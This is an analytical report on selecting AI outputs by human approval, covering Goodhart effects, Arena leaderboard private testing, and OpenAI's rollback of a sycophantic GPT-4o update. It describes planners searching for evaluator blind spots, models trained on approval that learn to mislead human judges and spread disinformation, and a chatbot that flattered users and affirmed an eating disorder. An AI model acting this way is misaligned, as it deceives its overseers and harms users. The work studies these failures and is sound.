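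Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets the top rating, perhaps because it contains an argument that the evaluator can't see through. A batch of five has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including such a plan. For a batch of 1,000 the chance is about 1 in 10. A batch of 100,000 will almost certainly include several, and one of them will win however good the other plans are.

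These figures assume that the generator draws plans blindly. A planner that aims for high ratings could look for the evaluator's errors and find them much faster. Suppose one warehouse employee wants the building to be safe and another wants the safety inspector to rate it safe. Both will clear the fire exits, but only the second has a reason to find out which doors the inspector never opens. A sharper inspector makes the second employee's task harder but doesn't change his goal. On this view, it is a mistake to build a planner that aims for good evaluations and then rely on the evaluator to withstand it.

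The argument is strongest when the planner's goal is the rating itself and the planner can search a huge space of plans. It is much weaker when applied to a person who thinks of a few plans and takes the one that seems best. She uses ratings too, but she isn't looking for whatever would impress her most. An open agency could be close to either case, depending on how its developers train the generators and how many plans they consider.

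Formal proof doesn't remove the problem. A reader of davidad's draft commented that an AI capable of finding a policy that satisfies the theorem is also putting adversarial pressure on the theorem. If the world model has a gap, the search may find a policy that satisfies the theorem only because of the gap. As a defence, the draft proposes running the same kind of search deliberately, before any planning. Some of the AI modellers look for courses of events that the formal model allows but people would find very surprising. Some of the systems that help people state their wishes look for outcomes that meet every stated wish but people would strongly disapprove of. For the shop, such a search might turn up a month with no refunds and no complaints because everyone had given up. The manager could then add the missing requirement before the optimizer could exploit its absence.

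### Separate planners and rival critics

One reply to the objection is that nobody has to train the generators on the chooser's verdicts. A model that learned to write plans from records of past projects may write poor ones, but that training doesn't particularly favor plans that fool the chooser. Drexler's 2019 rule for scoring advice as if the client had taken it has a similar purpose, since it removes the adviser's reward for being persuasive.

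This reply is right about the planner's incentives, but if critics cut 1,000 honest plans to five, the five will still include a disproportionate share of plans that the critics overrated. The separation is also hard to maintain, because records of which plans the manager accepted are an obvious source of training data for a developer who wants better plans. Even without training, the manager will probably keep using generators whose plans she likes and drop the others.

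Another reply is that rival critics will expose a plan's faults. In the 2026 framework, competing systems propose plans and criticize each other's, so a critic gains by exposing a fault that a rival has an incentive to hide. Drexler gives the same answer to the worry that AI components might collude against people, arguing that adversarial roles, varied training and limits on communication would make it hard for them to cooperate.

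How well several critics screen plans depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans have a serious fault and each of three critics misses 20 of those 100. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same plan less than once on average (100 × 0.2³ = 0.8). If instead ten of the faults are of a kind that none of the critics recognizes, and each critic's other ten misses are random, about ten faulty plans will get past all three, although each critic is as accurate as before. A fourth critic with the same blind spot would hardly help, but even a mediocre one might help a lot if its blind spot were different.

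The critics' blind spots also matter more as the search gets longer. Once the critics have removed every fault they can recognize, the only bad plans left are those with faults they can't. If the generators then learn from the plans that survived, they will produce more plans with these faults. Varied critics increase the search needed to find a plan that fools everyone, but they don't limit the search itself.

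### Do critics help people judge?

All this assumes that people can make good use of criticism. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of CriticGPT, was an early test with computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described them as a reviewer would, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on these examples. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. OpenAI also reported that evaluators preferred critiques from people working with CriticGPT to those from people working alone more than 60% of the time.

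The critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Teams of a person and the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. The people therefore contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms, while the critic found most of the bugs. Rejecting false alarms is useful but offers little protection against faults the critic misses. The study measured the quality of critiques, and a manager with a better critique could still choose the wrong pipeline.

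In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true after either hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides or consulting a single adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% over the single adviser. The gain was largest for people with mainstream beliefs, at 15.2%, but sceptics who had started out wrong also improved, by 4.7%. This supports Drexler's preference for rival advisers over a single one. COVID-19 claims are a favourable test, though, because the honest side can cite a good deal of public evidence, whereas a critic of a new pipeline may have only a few hours of test results.

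How an AI critic presents its help also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain et al., 2025) studied people checking the factual accuracy of AI output with an AI assistant. The assistant made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A critic that gives the manager a verdict such as "this pipeline is unsafe, 90% confident" may therefore help her less than one that shows her six e-mails in which customers gave up.

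### Who is choosing?

A manager who relies on a critic could remain the final selector in name while the critic makes most of the choices. Suppose the critic recommends one of five pipelines each time and she follows it 95% of the time. Once the recommendation is known, her decision can add at most 0.39 bits of information, compared with 2.3 bits for a free choice among five and zero if she always followed the recommendation.

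A good critic and a careful manager should usually agree, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the manager has stopped choosing. Whether her choices help the shop depends on why she rejects the recommendation in the other 5% of cases. The shop would do better without her if she does so only when she is in a bad mood, but she helps it a lot if those are the cases where the critic missed something serious.

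Evidence that machines judge more accurately than people adds to the pressure to hand them the choice openly. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, AI judges imitating people with particular beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Jain and colleagues got better results by dividing cases between people and an AI rater, according to the rater's confidence, than by using either alone. This is a sensible way to check facts, but in an open agency people would never see the plans that the critic is confidently wrong about, which are the plans that a search for the critic's errors would find.

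Drexler would probably answer that people can keep control without matching their advisers' knowledge, just as a board can oversee a rocket project without understanding every part of the rocket. But the board can see when a rocket explodes and dismiss the advisers responsible. The shop will learn fairly soon if a pipeline gives wrong answers, but it will learn much later, if ever, that a pipeline has been wearing customers out. For faults that take this long to show, the manager has to test the critic herself. She could put a pipeline with a known fault on the shortlist, have the critic recommend it to her colleagues, and see whether any of them object.

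## Experiments in which optimizing for approval misled the judges

The earlier model, in which a plan's rating is its true quality plus an independent error, can also describe the shop's manager. She approves of a pipeline partly because it is good and partly for other reasons, such as a friendly tone or a confident summary. We can call the effect of these other reasons appeal. If appeal has the same spread as quality (the earlier error had half that spread), the top-rated of 16 candidates will be, on average, 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in both quality and appeal. With 1,000 candidates, both figures rise to 2.29.

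On average, the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of approval is √2 times that of quality or appeal alone, so the winner's approval is on average 2.50 above the mean, half from quality and half from appeal. The manager selects for appeal as strongly as for quality, but quality still rises because a candidate with very high approval probably has a good deal of both.

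The gain is split evenly between appeal and quality only if the two vary equally among the pipelines. If an automatic filter has left five pipelines so similar in quality that quality varies only a fifth as much as appeal, the manager's pick gains 1.14 standard deviations of appeal and only 0.05 of quality on the same scale. Since all five are about equally good, her choice does little to harm or improve the result.

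If candidates gain appeal at the expense of quality, picking the top-rated one can even lower quality, and more so when the list is longer. Suppose appeal varies twice as much as quality and the correlation between them is −0.6, perhaps because the replies that please people most promise too much. The top-rated of 16 candidates is then 0.22 standard deviations below average in quality, and the top-rated of 1,000 is 0.40 below.

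### Heavy-tailed errors

Even when errors of judgement are unrelated to quality, quality can stop rising if a few of the errors are enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for a score that equals true value plus an error. The result depends on the error having a heavy tail, which means that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls.

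Suppose a candidate's quality and appeal add up to a total approval of 6, with the average of each set at 0. If both are normally distributed, an even split of 3 and 3 is about 8,100 times as likely as average quality with an appeal of 6. If the likelihood of a large appeal instead falls only with the cube of its size, average quality with an appeal of 6 is about 11 times as likely as the even split, and this ratio grows quickly as the total rises. Kwa and colleagues show that in such cases, if quality has a sufficiently light tail, the expected quality of an accepted candidate returns to the average of the unselected ones as the standard for acceptance rises without limit. Some selection may therefore improve quality, while a great deal more brings no improvement over the average. If appeal also has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising with the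 standard.

Heavy tails also make limiting divergence from the original generator a poor safeguard. Suppose that before training, a generator produced a result with a score of a million once in a trillion attempts, and training raises this to once in 100,000. The average score rises by 10, but the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two candidates. If the million points are all error, the developer sees a large improvement in the average score and almost no divergence.

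It isn't clear that real errors are like this. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, AI models trained to predict people's preferences. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for texts it would rate very highly. Using the highest-rated one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This suggests light tails, but their reassuring theorems also require errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues warn that real errors probably aren't.

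They did not test human judgements. A manager who marks out of ten can't give a score of a million, which rules out the most extreme version, but she can still give a ten to a terrible pipeline, as in the earlier example of the rare harmful plan with a top rating.

### Gentle selection and human ratings

Changes in quality are partly measurable in practice. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, forecast how much human-rated quality will improve when a developer selects for some other score. Their method needs items that at least two people have rated. It approximates the gain as A√d + Bd, where d is the divergence in nats, A measures how closely the score tracks quality, and B measures how the curve bends. When A is positive, a negative B means that the gain has begun to level off. In the model of equal quality and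 appeal, if the selection shifts weight smoothly towards higher scores, A is 1 and B is 0. Quality then grows with the square root of the divergence and never declines.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in each dataset and tested the forecast on the rest. For a set of machine-written summaries, shifting weight towards high-scoring items by 0.10 nats raised human ratings by 0.215 points on average. The forecast was off by 0.017 points, or by 0.031 without the B term. Across the four settings tested, the B term typically made up 1% to 13% of the predicted gain, so the curves stayed close to the simple model's square-root curve.

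These results cover only a very small range of divergence. Choosing the better of two candidates usually produces a divergence of 0.17 to 0.19 nats, which is beyond the 0.10 that Choi and colleagues checked. Only 4 of their 2,101 best-of-n cases fell within that limit. They also trained a small language model three times, and the gain was about half of what ideal selection would have given at the same divergence. Another AI model judged the quality in that test, so it provides little evidence about human judges.

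Another difficulty is that ratings can't always show where approval and quality differ. In much of the data, one person's rating was the score to optimize, and the average rating from the others stood in for quality. This method can reveal a summary that pleases one rater and disappoints the rest, but it misses a false statement that every rater likes, because the statement raises both scores. To detect such errors, researchers need something to compare the summary with, such as a known right answer.

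The number of past judgements also limits the useful divergence. In the model that Aouad and colleagues use for learned scores, there is no information about a candidate that no judge has compared with another, so choosing it gains nothing on average. Their formula implies that doubling the useful divergence requires roughly the square of the number of comparisons, for example 10,000 instead of 100. Noise in the judgements doesn't change this upper limit, but it can make the limit harder to approach.

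### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the reactions of simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou checked the models' claims against these source texts. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

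For each source text, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers with different life stories, who wrote down their thoughts and picked the message they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on these reactions in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that most readers chose. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the readers' thoughts. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

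The trained models then competed against their untrained versions, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. With text feedback, Qwen won 57.5% of the social media contests and Llama won 54.9% of the election contests. In sales, Llama's best win rate was 56.3%, after rejection fine-tuning, while Qwen hardly improved with either method.

To measure deception, El and Zou gave GPT-4o each message with its source text and asked whether the message had a particular fault. The table gives the percentage of messages with each fault, averaged over three runs of this check.

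| Fault | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| Elections: populism | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
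| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose with both methods. The exception was the rate of disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell even though the posts became more popular.

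Some of the faults were small. One news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the post written after text feedback gave 80. An untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material, while the pitch written after text feedback described soft silicone, which wasn't in the product description. The most common fault was populism, which included language such as an attack on "the radical progressive left". This may be divisive, but it isn't necessarily false.

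The size of the effect varies a lot. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, and all three runs of the check agreed closely. The evidence from sales is much weaker. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to three or four extra pitches in 1,024, and repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches differed by more than that. El and Zou's summary reports this rise beside a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from a different training method, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

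Human annotators checked 20 messages for each fault and mostly agreed with GPT-4o. The main exception was unsafe encouragement, where GPT-4o missed four of the ten cases that people identified.

El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on real people. They showed participants pairs of pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The trained model's pitch won 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to its 55.9% win rate with simulated readers, so the simulated readers were a good guide to what people would choose.

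But deception can explain only a small part of this preference. GPT-4o judged that 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product. Even if deception made all of those pitches win, when they would otherwise have won half the time, it would account for only 1.3 points of the 6.2-percentage-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, which could have made the descriptions better or merely more attractive.

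El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, sex, education, income and location instead of by life stories. The trained models again won more contests, but the effect of training on honesty differed with this audience. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, disinformation in elections did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. El and Zou suggest that real users might push a model towards honesty in some cases, because they can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications.

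### Judges with three minutes

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested human judges. They wanted to know whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would make a language model better at the task or only more convincing. In RLHF, developers usually collect people's judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and then train a language model to earn high predicted ratings.

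Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. The right answers were known in both tasks, so the researchers could count the judges' mistakes.

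Training raised approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the answers and programs were correct hardly more often than before. The judges also got worse at telling correct answers and programs from incorrect ones. The last column below covers only the questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training score | All verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
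|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from general chat ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's summary are therefore percentage points, from the first and third rows. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

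The students were misled even though they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. These programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass every test a judge wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program, but the judge's own tests found faults only in the untrained model's program. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

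Later work has cast doubt on whether this was ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the experiment. According to their full account on ICLR Blogposts, the training software cut the passages so short that the language model lacked the text needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model saw none of the passage, so it could reward an argument that sounded right but couldn't check the answer. In their rerun of the original design, the language model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

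Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could read them, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full text. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. In the programming task, the software had also truncated about a third of the problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the result.

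Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since hurried people don't check long documents either. That is reasonable to study, but the paper didn't mention it and presented the training as standard. Its results are still evidence that people can become easier to mislead when neither the generator nor the judge in training has the facts, but they are poor evidence that RLHF usually has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

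The criticism suggests showing the shop's manager the customers' e-mails and the help pages, which would give accurate replies a better chance of being chosen. If she sees only a summary of each pipeline, a search that learns from her choices may improve little besides the summaries. In the programming task, however, the judges could see the whole program and still accepted many that didn't work.

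### One choice and many past choices

When the manager chooses once from a finished list, the chance that she picks a misleading candidate can't exceed the chance that the list contains one, as in the earlier example of rare harmful plans.

Training the generator on past choices removes this limit, as El and Zou's figures show. Before training, 1.66% of Qwen's social media posts contained disinformation. Choosing the better of two posts could have raised this to 3.3% at most, and only if readers always preferred the false post. Rejection fine-tuning on such choices raised it to 3.97%, and text feedback to 4.79%, so the model must have done more than reproduce the readers' picks. It may have learned a more dramatic style from the winning posts and applied it too widely, or the training may have had a side effect unrelated to what readers liked. El and Zou's comparison with the untrained model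 can't separate these explanations.

Wen and colleagues also studied a trained generator, although the training score only approximated human judgments. Choi and colleagues mostly studied selection from a fixed set, where mild optimization pressure still improved human-rated quality. The heavy-tail result about raising the standard for acceptance also concerns selection from a fixed set, while the result about divergence applies to training as well. A shop that uses the manager's pick once and then discards the record is closer to the fixed-set case. If the shop saves her picks and trains next month's generator on them, the experiments with trained generators are the better guide, and their results are less reassuring.

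Neither training experiment followed one careful person through many rounds. El and Zou went through their training data once, and Wen and colleagues trained against a fixed score. Fifty weeks of choices could turn out better if the manager notices a misleading style and starts rejecting it, or much worse if the generator learns which faults she never notices.

AI systems can also influence people without being trained on those people's choices. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On political questions, AI moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, and it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Much of its advantage seems to have come from how much it could write, since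 its replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had been coached. Persuading people isn't the same as misleading them, and none of these people were choosing a pipeline. The manager might still benefit from limiting how much an AI adviser can write in favour of its recommendation, as long as she can look up the evidence herself.

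## Chatbot releases selected by users' votes

Chatbot developers also let people's approval influence what they release, on a far larger scale than any of these experiments. In April 2025, Meta promoted its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a score from a public voting site, but the voters had rated a different version from the one people could download. That month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, after users in a trial liked the new version. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people.

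### Votes between two anonymous answers

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a request, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or call a tie. The site started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and grew into a company called LMArena and, more recently, Arena. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rate players in sports and online games. The gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. A model 10 points ahead should win about 51% of its contests, and one 100 points ahead about 64%.

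A developer can enter several unreleased versions of a chatbot under code names, wait for visitors to vote, and release whichever version scores highest. The developer still makes the final choice, but the visitors' votes largely determine it.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the main site in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. They found 16 more on the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they dropped, and Singh and colleagues couldn't see those scores, so they don't know whether Meta published its best score. The paper discloses that several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

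To measure what a developer could gain from multiple entries, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site's operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if these are the usual 95% margins. Two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably preferred one of them.

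### The best of 27 equal variants

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants that are all equally good. Each score is the same true value plus an independent, normally distributed error, and the developer publishes the highest. If Φ(x) is the chance that one error is below x standard errors, the chance that all 27 are below x is Φ(x)²⁷. The average of the largest error is therefore

∫ x · 27 φ(x) Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 2.00,

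where φ is the density of the normal curve and the integral covers all values of x. On average, the published score is 2.0 standard errors too high, although the chosen variant is no better than the other 26.

The size of this effect in points depends on the number of votes. A vote between evenly matched models is like a coin toss, so a win rate measured over 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, or roughly 6 points on Arena's scale. The table gives the average excess in the published score.

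| Equal variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Points after 1,000 votes each | Points after 3,000 votes each | Points after 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

An extra 13 points raises a model's predicted win rate only from 50% to 52%, but it can move the model up several places. In ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report of the Arena rankings for 12–18 October, the models in second to tenth place are within 13 points of one another.

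The figures would be lower if the variants' scores tended to be too high or too low together. Yang and Chen (2026) studied this in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* for tests with fixed questions, where similar models get many of the same questions right. In their examples, 27 related variants needed the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they were. On Arena, different people give each variant different requests, so the errors should be closer to independent.

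### The operators' reply

Arena disputed both the size of the effect and its importance. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. It also objected to Singh and colleagues' simulation of the gain from private testing, because the result depended on how widely they assumed the variants' scores would vary.

That objection seems right. The paper gives two inconsistent results for the simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The first would require scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. Arena's simulation, which used real voting data, produced a gain of about 11 points from 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table.

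*Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, separates luck in the votes from real differences between variants. If the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the votes add errors with a standard deviation of 6, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 10. The winner then scores about 20 points above the average variant, of which 12.8 points are real popularity and 7.2 are luck.

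New votes after the release gradually reduce the part of the score that came from luck. If the old votes still count, an excess of 13 points after 3,000 votes falls to about 8 after another 2,000, and to 3 after another 10,000. Arena therefore promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

New votes correct the score but don't change which variant the developer released. That variant is still 12.8 points more popular than the average one. More votes before the choice would have widened that gap, up to 16 points if the scores had no error. Arena argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best models, but if approval is quality plus appeal, as the earlier model assumes, some of those 16 points would be appeal.

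The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed with the site's first reply, which stressed that it published only the scores of models that developers released. He thought the reply failed to address the main problem, that a developer could still enter dozens of models and quietly drop all but the highest scorer. This rewards developers for tailoring models to the site and hides how good their models usually are.

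### Llama 4's two versions

Meta's launch announcement, quoted by Willison, gave an "experimental chat version" of Maverick a score of 1,417. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version ranked second on the site. The version Meta released for download ranked 32nd when the site's operators tested it a few days later.

The operators published more than 2,000 contests involving the chat version, including both answers and the voters' choices. Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often contained emojis. The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized model designed to appeal to human voters.

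Luck in the votes probably can't explain such a large fall. In Singh and colleagues' tests, models were about four points apart. At that spacing, a fall of 30 places would be more than 120 points, many times the excess expected from choosing the best of 27 equally good variants. This comparison is rough because the models near the top may have been closer together, but voters very likely preferred the chat version's answers.

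Length and formatting seem to explain only part of the preference. The site's "style control" setting statistically adjusts scores for these features, and with it on, the chat version fell only from second to fifth. Voters may also have liked its tone, or the adjustment may have missed some of the effect of style.

The released version wasn't a particularly weak model. On Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, it ranks 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time of its release, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The two lists cover different models, so 15th and 32nd aren't directly comparable. None of these rankings measures whether the chat version's answers were more or less accurate. It's also unclear how much of its popularity came from choosing among variants rather than from training. Choosing one of 27 variants supplies at most 4.8 bits of information, while training could have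 changed every answer.

Developers can also train on the data they receive from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that this test has only 500 fixed requests and uses an AI judge, so it doesn't show how human voters would respond. The result still suggests that a model can get much better at the kind of request people send to the site without getting much better in general.

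### An update that users liked

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong with GPT-4o. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gave a more complicated explanation.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

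OpenAI then tested the update in several ways. Automated evaluations on stored examples generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, a risk staff had discussed for some time. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The results were favourable.

Expert testers also talked to the model. None explicitly reported sycophancy, but some were concerned about the change in its tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were enough to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update because users in the trial had liked the model, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

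The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, in addition to giving excessive compliments. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT responded with lines celebrating hunger.

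### Why the trial was a weak check

OpenAI had added a reward for thumbs-ups to the model's training, and then counted thumbs-ups in the A/B test, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The model was therefore likely to do well in the test whether it had become more helpful or merely more agreeable.

The testers' impressions were vague, but they came from a different kind of examination than the A/B test. Suppose one update in ten is too flattering, and testers find that half of those feel off, along with a tenth of the good ones. A report that an update feels off then raises the chance that it is too flattering from 10% to 36%. If flattering and good updates do equally well in A/B tests, a favourable result leaves that chance at 36%. OpenAI could reasonably have launched anyway if the testers complained about most updates. Neither account includes how often they complained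 or figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how strong the warning was.

### A crowd and a small team

Each person in the two crowds approved of one answer at a time, and the companies added up the approvals. Nobody chose a flattering model or one that filled its answers with emojis. An answer that pleases someone once may become irritating or harmful when every conversation goes the same way, and a single vote can't show that. OpenAI made a similar point in its first account, admitting that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

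Arena's voters had no way to reject a release. They could call a tie, but the leaderboard would still rank the models, and Meta would decide which version to promote and which to release. Even a voter who suspected that the chat version was designed to please voters could only vote against it in one contest.

OpenAI's decision makers had a veto and time to use it, as Drexler's scheme requires, and some of their own testers had given them a reason to refuse the update. They relied on users' approval to settle the doubt, so their veto did almost nothing to keep the selection pressure from user feedback from reaching the public. OpenAI's control over ChatGPT was more useful after the launch, because it could replace the model for everyone within a day. Meta, by contrast, couldn't have recalled copies of Llama 4 that people had already downloaded.

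### Changes by late 2026

OpenAI responded to the failure by changing its release rules. It said in May 2025 that it would treat problems with a model's honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Under these rules, the doubts about GPT-4o could have stopped the update if someone had judged them serious enough.

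User approval still influences how OpenAI develops its models. In January 2026, LMArena (2026) listed OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories that used its evaluations to improve their models for user preferences. LMArena sells such evaluations to AI companies, so it now earns money by helping the companies that compete in its public ranking.

The site has addressed the Llama 4 problem more directly than it has addressed private testing. LMArena's September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025) did not require developers to confirm that the tested and released models were the same. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required developers to confirm this in writing if they wanted a score listed before the full public release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs.

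Developers can still test several variants privately. Under Arena's policy in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, they receive the results in private and can withdraw a variant during testing. The policy includes neither of the rules that Singh and colleagues had recommended, which were to publish every result and to limit the number of variants tested at a time, for example to three. If a model was tested anonymously, its score is marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. This rule is broader than the 2025 promise, which applied only when a developer had tested more than 10 variants, but it no longer specifies how many votes are needed.

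Arena has also begun to measure things that voters may miss. In July 2026, it added a ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking, because checking claims by hand is slow and votes may not reflect errors. Users had to switch this ranking on, so the default still showed preference alone. On 8 October, according to its *Product Changelog*, Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures unauthorized actions, false attribution and false claims to have completed a task. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary results, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. None of these measures covers flattery, so the results provide little evidence of whether OpenAI has fixed the problem it had with GPT-4o.

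In July, Arena also introduced AutoEvals, which rate models with reward models trained on millions of users' preferences. Arena presents them as a way to get ratings immediately while human votes accumulate. Similar scores could make selection for approval much faster. If developers used them on unreleased variants, they would no longer need thousands of votes for each one and could search through thousands of variants instead of 27. People might then vote only on the variant with the highest score.

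## How many options a person can compare

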